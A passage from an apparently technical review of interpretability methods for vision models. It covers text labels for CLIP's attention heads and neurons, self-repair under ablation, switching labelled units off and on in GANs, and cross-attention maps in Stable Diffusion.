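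Their own method picks out heads without using sentences. It takes Waterbirds pictures with mismatched backgrounds, compares those that CLIP gets wrong with those it gets right, and flags the heads that contribute more to the wrong answers. To test whether these heads carried background information, the researchers removed them and asked CLIP to name the background instead of the bird. This hurt CLIP's performance far less than removing another set of heads, chosen for their role in recognising backgrounds. Removing the flagged heads also did little harm when CLIP had to name bird and background together.

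Yeo and colleagues conclude that the suspect heads encode the association between a background and a type of bird, while other heads encode the background itself. A list of place names would fit both kinds of head, so a reader can tell from labels like "Urban park greenery" and "Tranquil boating on a lake" that a head has to do with places, but not which kind it is.

The two methods agreed better on gender. On FairFace, a dataset of portraits, the researchers measured how unevenly men and women appeared among the pictures that best matched phrases like "a photo of an evil person". In two of the three models, removing the heads found from TextSpan's sentences reduced this imbalance by the same amount as removing those found from CLIP's errors. The researchers describe the two sets of heads as similar.

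### Encoders without a text encoder

Most image encoders have no text encoder to supply sentences, and many have a more complicated structure than CLIP's. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) extended the approach to five of them: DeiT, Swin and MaxViT, trained to classify ImageNet pictures, and DINO and DINOv2, trained without labels.

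An automatic procedure splits the final image vector into contributions. It walks backwards through the recorded computation and breaks up every linear operation into its summands until it meets a non-linear one. A second procedure translates the contributions into CLIP's space. It trains a linear map fᵢ for each component i (a head, or the neurons of one layer) by minimising

1 − cos(Σᵢ fᵢ(cᵢ), v) + λ Σᵢ ‖fᵢᵀfᵢ − I‖

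averaged over many pictures, where v is CLIP's vector for the same picture. The first part makes the translated contributions add up to something that points in the same direction as v. The second part keeps each map close to a rotation. Without it, a map could stretch a minor direction of a head's output until it dominated, and TextSpan would then choose sentences for something the head hardly does.

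DeiT's final layer contains a vector for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. TextSpan can label DeiT's components with these vectors directly, or with CLIP's vectors for the same class names after translation, and comparing the two sets of labels tests the translation. On average, the two sets shared 18.5 per cent of the ten labels per component. The overlap was 8 per cent with one shared map for all components and 15.5 per cent with separate maps but no rotation penalty. Chance would give about 1 per cent, so the translation preserves some information, but more than four in five labels changed, some of them to closely related classes.

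Balasubramanian and colleagues also doubt that heads should have names. They found that one component often encodes several features and that many components encode the same feature. In Swin and MaxViT, single components did not respond strongly to any feature, but several together did. They therefore score each component on each feature. For the feature "location", they embed seven example words, such as "beach" and "forest", and measure how closely the component's contribution follows the whole image vector within the space of those words. A person still has to choose the features and the examples.

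On a rebuilt version of Waterbirds, they removed the ten components that scored high for location and low for birds. Worst-group accuracy rose in all six encoders. It increased from 50.7 to 74.4 per cent in CLIP, from 80.0 to 91.1 in DINO, and from 96.7 to 97.8 in DINOv2.

The encoders also differed in how much they relied on their last layers. When the team ablated layers one by one, starting with the last, the accuracy of CLIP and DINOv2 soon dropped to zero. The four encoders trained on ImageNet reached zero only after losing more than half their layers. In those models, a head can have a clear role and still be easy to replace. Convolutional versions of CLIP, by contrast, have few heads for the number of concepts they learn, so *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) labels neuron-head pairs.

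### How much the labels owe to the pool

TextSpan can only choose sentences that are in its pool. Suppose that nobody had thought to include "round" in the invented example. TextSpan would choose "ball" first and "red" second. These two also explain all of the variance, since any two different directions do so in two dimensions. The score would therefore not show that a better word was missing, and a reader would conclude that the head was about red balls.

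GPT-3.5 wrote the real pool, starting with general descriptions of images. After looking at initial results, the researchers asked for more sentences about the patterns they had found, such as colours and letters. This was sensible, because a list can only show that a head specialises in letters if the pool contains several sentences about letters. But it also makes how coherent a head looks depend partly on how many sentences the pool has on its subject. If the pool had contained only one sentence about a letter, the other four entries in the letter head's list would have been about something else, and the head might have looked as muddled as head 6 of layer 21.

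The group also tried a pool of 28,767 sentences written for the ImageNet classes. This pool gave higher accuracy when each head had only a few sentences, and about the same accuracy when each had 60. So two quite different sets of labels can preserve CLIP's behaviour about equally well.

Five sentences also leave much of the output of late-layer heads unexplained. Basile and colleagues measured how much of a head's variance lies along its first principal component, the single direction with the greatest variance. In large vision transformers, this share was about 50 per cent in early layers and only about 10 per cent in late ones. No sentence can explain more variance than this direction does, so the top five explain on average at most about half of the variance in the late heads, and probably much less.

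The same study chose sentences for the first principal component alone and compared them with TextSpan's. The two lists were extremely similar for the letter head but differed substantially for other heads, which suggests that no single direction captures the full role of those heads. The study also found that the outputs of late heads lie on curved surfaces, which straight sentence directions can only approximate.

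### From five sentences to one name

TextSpan returns sentences for each head, and summarising them with a name such as "colours" or "geolocation" requires a separate judgement. In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) used ChatGPT to name the heads in the last four layers of six CLIP models. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet then judged whether each of a head's top five sentences fitted its name. The head's consistency score is the number of sentences that all three models agreed fitted.

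Between 17 and 33 per cent of the heads got the full score of 5, depending on the model. For the head with the motor race and the street fashion, ChatGPT suggested "Professions", which fitted one sentence at most. A full score can mean little, because some of the heads that got it are named "Descriptions", "Visual" and "Subjects", which would fit almost any sentence about a picture.

The researchers then set the attention weights of whole groups of heads to zero. In all six models, accuracy on Food-101, a set of food photographs, fell more when they removed the fully consistent heads than when they removed those with scores of 0 or 1. In one version of ViT-B-16, accuracy fell from 88.7 to 76.4 per cent without the fully consistent heads and to 87.4 per cent without the low-scoring ones. But the groups differed in size. In the ViT-L-14 model with the most consistent heads, 21 heads had the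 full score and only 3 had a score of 0 or 1. Despite this difference, removing the low-scoring heads lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 more in three of the six models.

A fairer comparison removed the same number of random heads from outside the consistent group, and the consistent heads still mattered more. Their layer may explain part of this, because six of the ten fully consistent heads in that version of ViT-B-16 were in the last layer, where direct effects tend to be large.

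A narrower experiment gives better evidence for the names than a general drop in accuracy does, because it shows that they can predict which task will suffer when heads are removed. On Country-211, where CLIP has to recognise the country in which a photograph was taken, removing the heads named for locations lowered the accuracy of ViT-B-16 from 22.8 to 14.1 per cent. Removing heads named for unrelated concepts had little effect.

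### Variance, importance and the indirect route

Without such an experiment, we can't tell from a list of sentences how much a head matters. If all four outputs in the invented example were a hundred times smaller, the head's effect on CLIP's score would be negligible, but TextSpan would still choose "round" and then "red" because it compares sentences only within one head.

A head's contribution can also vary widely without affecting which caption CLIP chooses. CLIP chooses between two captions by the difference between their scores, so a head affects the choice only through the dot product of its contribution with t₁ − t₂, the difference between the scaled caption vectors. A head that varies strongly along the "round" direction doesn't help tell an orange from a tennis ball if both captions lie equally far along that direction, but it may be decisive for telling an orange from a banana.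 Whether a head helps or hurts accuracy also depends on the task. Removing the place heads raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but lowered accuracy on CounterAnimal.

The Waterbirds experiment changed only direct effects, so information about the background could still reach the class token through later layers, especially from heads in layer 20.

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) intervened inside the running model instead of using a sentence pool. They studied a known weakness of CLIP, which may label a picture of a cat "goose" if someone sticks that word on it. They consider earlier text-based analysis of heads too superficial to explain this, since it found little more than that some heads read letters.

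For each head in the last fifth of the layers, they trained a network much like a sparse autoencoder to split the head's output into features. They then used CLIP to measure how similar the pictures that activate each feature are to one another. Pictures that activate a feature for ducks look alike, but those that activate a feature for written words may show a camera lens, a shop front and a book cover, with only the lettering in common, so their similarity is low. They treated heads whose features were activated by unusually dissimilar pictures as candidates for reading text.

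Low similarity could also mean that a feature is muddled. To check, the researchers added text at known places in pictures and calculated how much each feature's activation depended on the patches with text. In late layers, the heads that scored low on similarity also tended to depend on the text.

In the selected heads, they redirected the class token's attention from the patches to itself, so that these heads could no longer pass it information from the picture. On Disentangling, a set of photographs with misleading words, average accuracy over five CLIP models rose from 45.6 to 82.4 per cent. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, it fell from 81.5 to 80.5 per cent. When they switched a head off only if its output was unusually large, accuracy fell by 0.2 points on ordinary pictures and still reached 76.8 per cent on the misleading ones.

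Later layers could respond to this change, and CLIP's answers improved where they should if the label "reads text" is right. This is stronger evidence of dependence than a list of letters. But the label is much coarser, because it covers whole groups of heads, and it depends on the researchers having known in advance which behaviour they wanted to explain. TextSpan doesn't need that knowledge, so it is useful for finding candidates that nobody had thought to look for, such as a head for the seasons. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar selection procedure to models that write text, selecting from the model's own vocabulary.

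## Text labels for CLIP's neurons

CLIP's neurons are harder to label than its heads. Each of the 12 layers in ViT-B-32, a small version of CLIP, has 12 heads but about 3,000 neurons, so reading lists of sentences by hand is not practical. TextSpan also relies on a unit's direct contribution to the image vector, but Gandelsman and colleagues had found that the neurons' direct contributions are almost the same for every picture.

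*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) measures what a neuron adds to the image vector through later attention heads. The paper uses this measure instead of removing the neuron from the running model and observing the change after all later layers have responded, because many neurons encode the same concept and the others make up for the loss.

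### Later layers that offset a removal

In self-repair, later parts of a network change what they do after an earlier part is removed, offsetting some of the damage. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a text-only language model with 7 billion parameters. On 1,209 factual prompts, they measured how much each layer adds directly to the score of the most likely next word. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the score fell. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though later layers had also lost their usual input from it.

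The difference arose because a later attention layer contributed more than before, and late neuron layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

Removal experiments are hard to interpret because removing a neuron can lower a score by the same amount in models that work differently. Suppose a neuron adds 10 points to a score, and a later unit subtracts 7 points whenever the neuron is active. The total is 3, and it falls to 0 when the neuron is removed. Now suppose the later unit is instead a backup that adds 7 points only when the neuron is removed. The total falls from 10 to 7, which is also a loss of 3 points.

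Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent repair is of the subtracting kind. They weakened a signal in steps instead of deleting it, in four language models that had to judge whether statements were true. If λ is the strength of the signal, with 1 for the intact model, 0 for no signal and −1 for a reversed one, a later unit's contribution followed

E(λ) = own + γλ

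where "own" and γ are constants for that unit. A backup would stay flat until the signal was lost and then rise, but the measured responses were close to straight lines. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these worked against the signal. They were already doing so in the intact model.

These experiments all used language models, so they only suggest what may happen in CLIP. They also don't settle what it means for a neuron to be important. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) points out that if a component has a large direct effect but removing it changes nothing, it could be called irrelevant, or it could be called important because other components make up for its loss.

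### Tracing a neuron through later heads

The second-order effect avoids the problem by using only values recorded while the model runs normally. Suppose a neuron has activation pᵢ at position i. It adds pᵢw to the running sum there, where w is the neuron's vector of outgoing weights. A later head h computes a weighted sum over positions for the class token, with attention weights aₕᵢ and a matrix Wₕ. Part of what the head reads at position i is pᵢw, so part of its result comes from the neuron. Multiplying that part by P, the matrix that produces the image vector, and adding up all positions and all heads in later layers gives

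φ(I) = Σₕ Σᵢ (pᵢ · aₕᵢ) · (P Wₕ w)

for picture I. The first bracket is a number that changes with the picture. The second is a vector that depends only on the trained weights, and it lies in the joint image-text space, where one can compare it with a sentence.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on one snowy patch and 0 elsewhere, and there are two later heads. The first head gives the patch an attention weight of 0.5 and has the fixed vector (1, 0). The second gives it a weight of 0.1 and has the fixed vector (0, 1). The neuron's second-order effect is then (1.5, 0.3). If neither head attended to the patch, this effect would be zero, even if the neuron passed every test of the activation claim for "snow".

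The formula leaves out a neuron's effects on later neurons, its effects on where later heads attend, and its paths to the output through two heads in succession. Gandelsman and colleagues name the first two as limitations. If a later neuron cancels part of what an earlier one adds, as in the subtracting case above, the second-order effect will overstate the earlier neuron's contribution to the output.

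### Few pictures and one direction

The researchers tested how much each layer matters by replacing the second-order effects of all its neurons with their averages over about 5,000 ImageNet pictures. In ViT-B-32, accuracy fell most when they did this to layers 8 to 10, counting from zero. These layers come just before or among the attention layers with the largest direct effects. In the larger ViT-L-14, the biggest drop was smaller and the effects were spread over more layers.

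Each neuron mattered for less than 2 per cent of pictures. On the other pictures, replacing a neuron's effect with its average hardly changed accuracy, but doing so on only the 100 pictures where the effect was largest lowered accuracy significantly.

For layer 9, the researchers compared second-order effects with indirect effects, again treating all neurons in the layer together:

| Effect replaced with its average | Accuracy afterwards | Variance along one direction |
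|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |
| Indirect | 52.3% | 11.0% |

The paper attributes the higher accuracy in the second row to self-repair. The experiment altered the whole layer at once, so the compensation must have come from other layers and not from similar neurons in the same one. The second-order test, which gives 29.6 per cent, excludes repair by design and so shows how much information takes the second-order route. The 52.3 per cent figure shows how well CLIP performs without the layer's picture-specific output, so it is the relevant figure for claims about how much CLIP depends on the layer.

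The last column matters for labelling. A neuron in layer 9 passes through 24 later heads, each with its own fixed vector, so its effect could point in many directions. In practice, the researchers could approximate it as

φ(I) ≈ x(I) · r + b

where r is one fixed direction, b is the average effect, and x(I) is a number that depends on the picture. Using this approximation for every neuron in a layer barely changed accuracy, even though r covers only about half of the variance in layer 9. The other half may be irrelevant to ImageNet's classes, or the errors of thousands of neurons may cancel out.

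### Writing the direction as a sum of texts

With one direction per neuron, the labelling task is to write r as a weighted sum of a few text vectors:

r ≈ γ₁t₁ + γ₂t₂ + … + γₘtₘ

The researchers used a standard algorithm called orthogonal matching pursuit.

1. Find the text in the pool whose vector best matches r.
2. Choose the weights that bring the selected texts as close to r as possible.
3. Subtract the result from r, find the text that best matches the remainder, and repeat until there are m texts.

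A weight γ can be negative, which means that r points away from that text. The researchers tried values of m from 4 to 128 and three pools: the 10,000 and 30,000 most common English words, and about 28,000 picture descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for ImageNet's classes. These are some of the top texts for four neurons in layer 9, with m = 128:

| Neuron | From the descriptions | From the 30,000 words |
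|---|---|---|
| 4 | + "Picture with falling snowflakes", − "Picture with a bucket in a construction site" | + "snowy", + "frost", + "closings", + "advent" |
| 2914 | + "Photo that features a stretch limousine", + "Image capturing a suit with pinstripes" | + "motorhome", + "yacht", + "cirrus", + "cabriolet" |
| 974 | − "Photograph taken during a race", + "Silhouette of hammerhead shark with other ocean creatures" | + "runners", + "races", − "dolphin", + "expiration" |
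| 2002 | + "Image depicting a sustainable living option", + "Photo taken in a train yard", + "Rescue equipment" | − "genres", + "governance", + "gravel", + "conserve" |

Neuron 4 is clearly about winter. The list for neuron 2002 seems incoherent because gravel fits with a train yard but governance and sustainable living do not. A reader couldn't guess from this list which pictures the neuron affects.

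The signs for neuron 974 are opposite in the two columns. Races have a minus sign in the descriptions and a plus sign in the words, while sea animals have the reverse. This is probably because r is a principal component, which has no natural sign, so r and −r describe the same axis. Whether the neuron moves a picture towards a text therefore depends on the sign of x(I) as well as the sign in the list.

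Gandelsman and colleagues take the lists as evidence that CLIP's neurons are polysemantic. Neuron 2914 has its largest effects on pictures of both cars and boats, and its top 50 pictures include further concepts that the first four texts miss. Deciding how unrelated these concepts are takes some judgement. Limousines, yachts and pinstriped suits could all count as "luxury", but another of the neuron's top descriptions mentions the neck folds of a Bullmastiff. A mixed list can also arise when a neuron represents a single concept but the pool has no good word for it. The pictures are a useful second source of evidence because they don't depend on the pool.

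To test the sums, the researchers replaced each neuron's r with its text approximation and measured accuracy again. With 128 texts per neuron, accuracy came close to the original. Descriptions worked better than single words when there were few texts per neuron, but the gap disappeared as the number of texts grew.

As with the heads, accuracy at large m is weak evidence that the wording is right, because enough different texts can reproduce almost any direction. The comparison also lacked a pool of random vectors, which the study of heads had included. A reader shown four texts sees only a small part of the 128 that preserve CLIP's accuracy.

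The texts also describe only r, while a neuron's importance for a particular picture depends on x(I) too. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) measured how much this omission matters, using sparse-autoencoder features from CLIP's last layer instead of neurons. They deleted features in order of estimated importance and recorded how fast CLIP's score fell; a lower average score meant a better ranking. Ranking features only by how well their fixed directions matched the text gave 20.0. Rankings that also used the features' activations gave about 17, and a random order gave about 25. A component's fixed direction therefore helps describe its effect on the output, but is an incomplete guide to any single prediction.

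### Pictures designed to be misclassified

If the same neuron moves CLIP towards both deer and an unrelated object, adding that object to a picture of a dog might make CLIP answer "deer". Gandelsman and colleagues used this idea to test the text labels.

1. Compute v, the difference between the text vectors for "deer" and "dog".
2. Select the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions r are most closely aligned with v, in either sense.
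3. Give each word in the pool the score Σ γ · (v · r), summed over these neurons, where γ is the word's weight in the neuron's text sum.
4. Drop synonyms of "deer" and give the 25 highest-scoring words to a language model, LLaMA3. Ask it for descriptions of pictures that contain a dog and many of the listed things, but no deer.
5. Have an image generator draw ten pictures from each of ten descriptions. Remove by hand any that show a deer or lack a dog, and let CLIP choose between "dog" and "deer" for the rest.

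The sign of r is arbitrary, but this does not matter in step 3. Reversing r changes the sign of both γ and v · r, so their product stays the same.

The researchers ran each task three times and compared the method with three alternatives. One used 100 random neurons and another used text sums computed from indirect effects. The third ignored neurons and gave LLaMA3 the words whose vectors were most similar to v. The numbers are misclassified pictures out of 100, averaged over the three runs:

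| Picture shows → CLIP answers | Random neurons | Indirect effects | Similar words | Second-order effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

Averaged over the five tasks, second-order effects led to about 10 errors per 100 pictures, indirect effects and similar words to about 2 each, and random neurons to fewer than 1. Heatmaps of the misclassified pictures showed that the added objects contributed most to the wrong answer.

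This is stronger evidence than a plausible label, because people can often find a theme in a neuron's top pictures after the fact. The texts determined which objects went into new pictures, which tested whether the complete model would make predicted mistakes that nobody had observed yet, even though its later layers could have compensated. The similar-words baseline also shows that the neurons' text sums contain information about CLIP's errors that the class names alone do not.

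The effect is modest, however. Outside the dog and deer task, more than 90 per cent of the pictures failed to fool CLIP. Some may have failed because the language model or the image generator left out an object. For birds and frogs, the standard deviations over three runs were 4.5 for the second-order method and 2.9 for similar words, so the 3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The test also evaluates 100 neurons together, so it could succeed even if only a minority of them had good labels. It doesn't confirm any particular list, such as the one for neuron 2914. The researchers didn't remove the selected neurons to see whether CLIP then recovered the right answer, which would have tested whether the mistakes depend on those neurons.

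### Outlining objects with the selected neurons

The researchers also used these directions to outline objects. For each class name, they took the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose r had the largest dot product with the name's vector, ignoring the sign. They averaged these neurons' activation maps, rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1, and marked everything above 0.5 as the object.

On the ImageNet pictures with hand-drawn outlines, this method classified 78.1 per cent of pixels correctly, against 76.5 per cent for the group's earlier method based on direct contributions. The mean intersection over union was 59.0 per cent against 58.1. The gain is small, but the experiment showed that neurons chosen for what they contribute to the image vector were also active in the right parts of the pictures.

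They also tried the reverse, starting from a picture and collecting words from the neurons with unusually large effects on it. For each picture they show, between 29 and 59 neurons in layer 9 had effects that large, and their combined words fit the objects and places pictured. To their surprise, the top word for each picture appeared in the lists of only one or two neurons. If many neurons encode the same concept, different words apparently represent it in their lists.

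### Pairs of neurons and heads

The second-order calculation depends on CLIP's shared space for images and text. For other vision models, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer a substitute in *MICLIP*. They train a linear map that brings a layer's activations close to CLIP's vectors for the input picture and the model's predicted class. The map turns one neuron's activation into a vector, and the concepts nearest to that vector become the neuron's labels. But the map captures which predictions accompany an activation without tracing a path from the neuron to the output, so a neuron that is merely active alongside a class could receive that class as its label.

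CLIP also comes in versions whose image encoder is a ResNet, a convolutional network. There, a non-linear function follows every addition to the running sum, so the early layers' contributions don't add up to the output. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* therefore covers only the last convolutional layer, whose neurons feed into a single attention layer that produces the image vector:

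v = Σₙ Σₕ Σᵢ aₕᵢ · zᵢₙ · Wₕₙ

Here zᵢₙ is the activation of neuron n at position i, aₕᵢ is the attention that head h gives to that position, and Wₕₙ is the vector that connects the neuron to the output through that head. Summing over positions gives the contribution of one neuron through one head. The main model in the study, RN50x16, has about 147,000 neuron-head pairs.

The paper claims that neuron-head pairs overcome the limitations of single heads and single neurons. There are so few heads that each has to encode several concepts, and a neuron's total effect combines its effects through all the heads, which can point in different directions.

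The results on directions fit this account. With one direction per pair, accuracy stayed at 70.7 per cent, the same as for the intact model. With one direction per neuron, it fell to 66.9 per cent, and with four it was 70.0. The result for pairs follows from the formula, although the paper presents it as an empirical finding. Wₕₙ doesn't depend on the picture, so a pair can only contribute a multiple of one vector. The result for neurons is more informative because it shows that they need several directions in this model, whereas one was nearly enough in ViT-B-32.

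A fixed fifth of the pairs carried most of the information. Replacing the rest with averages lowered accuracy by only about 5 per cent. Keeping the top 10 per cent of pairs gave nearly 38 points higher accuracy than keeping the top 10 per cent of neurons. Some of this advantage is expected, because keeping a neuron means keeping its paths through all 48 heads, including the useless ones.

The researchers labelled each neuron-head pair with the same kind of weighted sum, using 30,000 common words. For neuron 624 alone, the top words were "wings", "butterfly" and "kite". For the same neuron paired with head 21, they were "butterfly", "roses" (with a negative weight) and "grizzlies" (with a positive weight). The pictures with the largest contributions from this pair mostly show clothing with butterflies on it, but none of the listed words refers to clothing. The pair's direction was also much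 closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing".

This may follow from the formula, in which the pair's direction is fixed but the size of its contribution depends on where head 21 attends. The direction may well mean "butterfly", but if the head attends more to clothing, butterfly clothing will produce the largest contributions without changing the direction. The word list would then correctly describe what the pair adds to the image vector, and the pictures would show when it adds the most. To find such narrower concepts, the researchers had to compare top pictures with ChatGPT's help and check the results by hand.

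Other labels fit less well. Neuron 1300 and its pair with head 46 have top pictures of people, but the pair's first word is "cnn". According to the paper, pairs also remain polysemantic. The paper reports that far more pairs than neurons have closely similar top pictures, but this compares raw counts, and there are 48 times as many pairs as neurons.

In a segmentation test on PASCAL Context, a dataset of scenes with many labelled objects, the researchers multiplied each selected neuron's activation map by a map of where its head contributes to the class name. The mean intersection over union was 26.2 per cent, compared with 22.8 for the best earlier method they tried on the same model. Neuron maps alone gave 16.5 and head maps alone 24.7. The best result required 20,000 neuron-head pairs per class. Using only the 100 best-matching pairs lowered the score to 20.0, although the researchers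 had expected a small number of well-matched pairs to work better. Evidently, a close match between a pair's direction and the class name is not enough to identify the few pairs that outline the object.

They also used pairs to track changes in a collection of car photographs sorted by year. For each concept, they selected five pairs from text alone, by similarity to the word, and measured the share of the image vector that these pairs contributed. This share's correlation with the true presence of the concept was 0.85 for "yellow" and 0.71 for "convertible".

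## Switching labelled units off and on in image generators

The text labels for CLIP's heads and neurons describe what each unit adds to a vector. An image generator produces a picture, so a researcher can switch off the units labelled "tree" and see whether the trees disappear. Bau and colleagues did this with GANs in 2018. Later groups adapted the idea to diffusion models, working mostly on attention heads.

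### Finding the units that produce an object

Bau and colleagues first matched units with objects, much as is done for image classifiers. They used a segmentation model to outline the objects and measured each match by intersection over union (IoU). In a generator of dining rooms, one unit matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. Matches with objects were most common in the middle layers. In a living-room generator with 14 convolutional layers, the first layer had almost none, layers 4 to 7 had many, and from layer 10 onwards the units matched materials, edges and colours instead.

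The labels mostly agreed with human judgement. People gave consistent names to 201 of the 512 units in one layer of a living-room generator. The method confidently labelled 154 of these, and raters accepted 149 of the labels. In one of the five disputed cases, people saw mostly sofas in the unit's top 20 pictures, while the method counted mostly ceilings in a sample of 1,000. "Ceiling" may describe that unit better, since it is based on far more pictures.

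To test whether a set of units U produces an object, the researchers forced the units off by setting their activations to zero. They forced them on by setting each unit to a constant, its average activation at places where the object appears. The other units in the layer kept their values, and the later layers turned the result into a new picture. The average causal effect of U on an object class c is

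δ(U → c) = E[s_c(x_on)] − E[s_c(x_off)]

where x_on and x_off are the pictures with the units forced on and off, s_c is 1 where the segmentation model finds the class and 0 elsewhere, and E is the average over pictures and positions. The researchers also divided by how often the class appears in unaltered pictures, which makes rare and common objects comparable.

In an invented example, trees cover 20 per cent of the unaltered pictures, 50 per cent when the units are on and 4 per cent when they are off. The effect is 0.46, or 2.3 after dividing by 0.20. If another set of units gave 50 per cent when on and 20 per cent when off, its effect would still be 0.30, even though switching it off removes no trees. Units can therefore have a large average causal effect because switching them on adds trees, even if the existing trees don't depend on them, so it helps to measure removal separately, as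 the team did when it removed objects from pictures.

Objects usually depended on more than one unit, and a layer of 512 units contains more than 10³⁵ different sets of 20. Instead of trying them all, the researchers gave each unit a number α between 0 and 1 for how far to switch it. They used gradient descent to find the values that

minimise −δ(α → c) + λ‖α‖

where the second term keeps the set of units small. The search started from the IoU scores, so the labels supplied the first guess. The researchers then kept the 20 units with the highest α.

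### Trees, chairs and doors

As researchers switched off more of the tree units in a generator of church exteriors, fewer trees remained but the buildings stayed. In a generator of conference rooms, switching off 20 units per type of object removed most of the people, curtains or windows. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms.

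Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that this type of scene always contains it. Such objects may also be hard to remove because more units match them. In one layer of a living-room generator, 65 of the 512 units matched sofas, so removing 20 of those would leave most of them in place. Because the experiment removed a fixed number of 20 units, it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

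In the reverse test, the researchers switched on 20 door units at a single position in a church picture. On a building, this added a door whose size, orientation and material suited the wall, or enlarged an existing door. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree. The researchers traced the change through the later layers and found that it had a larger effect near a building than near trees or sky.

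A label for what these units do therefore needs to mention the surroundings, for example "adds a door to a building". In the notation used earlier, the output is g(f(x), r(x)). The intervention set f to the same values everywhere, but r, the activations of the other units, differed between a wall and the sky. Bau and colleagues leave open why the later layers suppress a door in the sky. These layers may have learned where doors belong, or they may respond weakly because door activations in the middle of a sky never arose in training.

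The segmentation model used to measure the results can also make mistakes. In pictures from an older bedroom generator, it detected sky, ground and buildings because the pictures were so distorted. Bau and colleagues reduced the problem by ignoring units that were most active on unrealistic pictures. But if switching off a unit distorts a tree so badly that the segmentation model no longer recognises it, the tree is still counted as removed. In the church pictures, the trees visibly disappear and the buildings look intact, which helps to rule this out. It may be a bigger problem in larger generators, because Dravid's group later found that directly overwriting activations caused visible flaws in large, varied GANs.

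### Removing units that spoil pictures

Some units were most active on pictures with visible flaws, known as artifacts. A person could find 20 such units among the 512 in a layer in about ten minutes by looking at the ten pictures that most activated each unit. Bau and colleagues switched these units off and compared the new pictures with real photographs using the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which measures the difference between the statistics of two sets of pictures and is lower when they are more alike. The FID fell from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units gave 43.17. People judged the altered picture more realistic than the original in 72.4 per cent of comparisons for the artifact units and 49.9 per cent for the random ones.

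These results support the claim that the flaws depend on the artifact units, because switching the units off removed the flaws and left the rest of the picture unchanged. However, the researchers calculated the FID on 10,000 pictures chosen because they strongly activated those units. An ordinary sample would contain fewer flawed pictures, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

An automatic search also worked to some extent. It generated 200,000 pictures and, for each unit, calculated the FID of the 10,000 that activated it most. Of the 20 units with the worst FIDs, 10 were among the 20 that people had picked.

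### Which words an image position reads

Early versions of Stable Diffusion bring the prompt into the picture through cross-attention, so it is natural to ask which word each part of the picture reads. In each head, every image position has a vector called a query and every word has a vector called a key. The head compares them to get its attention weights:

weight of word k at position i = exp(qᵢ · kₖ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

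where d is the length of the vectors and j runs over all the words. The weights then determine how much the head copies of each word's value, a third vector that holds the content.

In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced DAAM, a method that turns these weights into one map per word. It takes a word's weights from every head, layer and denoising step, enlarges them to the size of the picture and adds them up. To outline an object, it marks every position whose total is at least a set fraction of the highest total, such as 0.4.

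The team tested the outlines on two sets of 100 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, in which they had outlined the named objects by hand. One set used ordinary captions, and the other used captions with nouns swapped to describe unlikely scenes. With the fraction set to 0.4, the average IoU was 60.7 per cent on the first set and 58.3 per cent on the second. Marking the whole picture would have scored about 20 per cent, and a model trained to segment pictures from text scored about 71 per cent. For adjectives, verbs and other words without a clear outline, people rated the maps between 3.4 and 4.2 on a five-point scale, after the team left out words that raters found too abstract.

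The researchers also used the maps to study prompts that produce wrong pictures, generating pictures for 1,000 prompts that each named two objects. Both objects appeared in 52 per cent of pictures when they came from the same category, such as a giraffe and a zebra, and in 61 per cent when they did not. The two words' maps overlapped about twice as much for objects of the same category (an IoU of 46.7 per cent, compared with 22.9), and pictures with high overlap were much more often wrong. But the overlap could be a result of the mistake, because if the model draws only a giraffe, there is no separate animal for the map of "zebra" to cover.

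Tang and colleagues did intervene in a small experiment with adjectives. For the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map for "rusty" covered much of the picture, not only the shovel. They fixed all the attention weights and then replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden". The shed turned grey or wooden along with the shovel. Since the weights were fixed, the difference must have come from the content that the heads copied to both the shovel and the shed.

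DAAM sums attention weights over all heads equally, although the heads copy different content. A head with a large weight and a short value vector copies little into the picture, but its weight counts in full. The sum also hides differences between heads. If half the heads attend to "mouse" where the picture shows an animal and half where it shows a computer mouse, the map covers both places and doesn't show that the heads differ.

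### Letting the heads vote

*Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2024) uses a voting scheme to find which concepts each cross-attention head in Stable Diffusion v1.4 responds to. The model has 128 of these heads, 8 in each of its 16 cross-attention layers.

1. Choose 34 concepts, such as "Color", "Animals" and "Material", and ten example words for each. GPT-4o helped to write both lists.
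2. Generate a picture from an ordinary prompt. At each of the 50 denoising steps and for each head, draw one example word at random from every concept.
3. Calculate how strongly the picture's positions would attend to each of the 34 words if these were the words of the prompt. Average the weights over all positions.
4. Give one vote to the concept whose word has the highest average.
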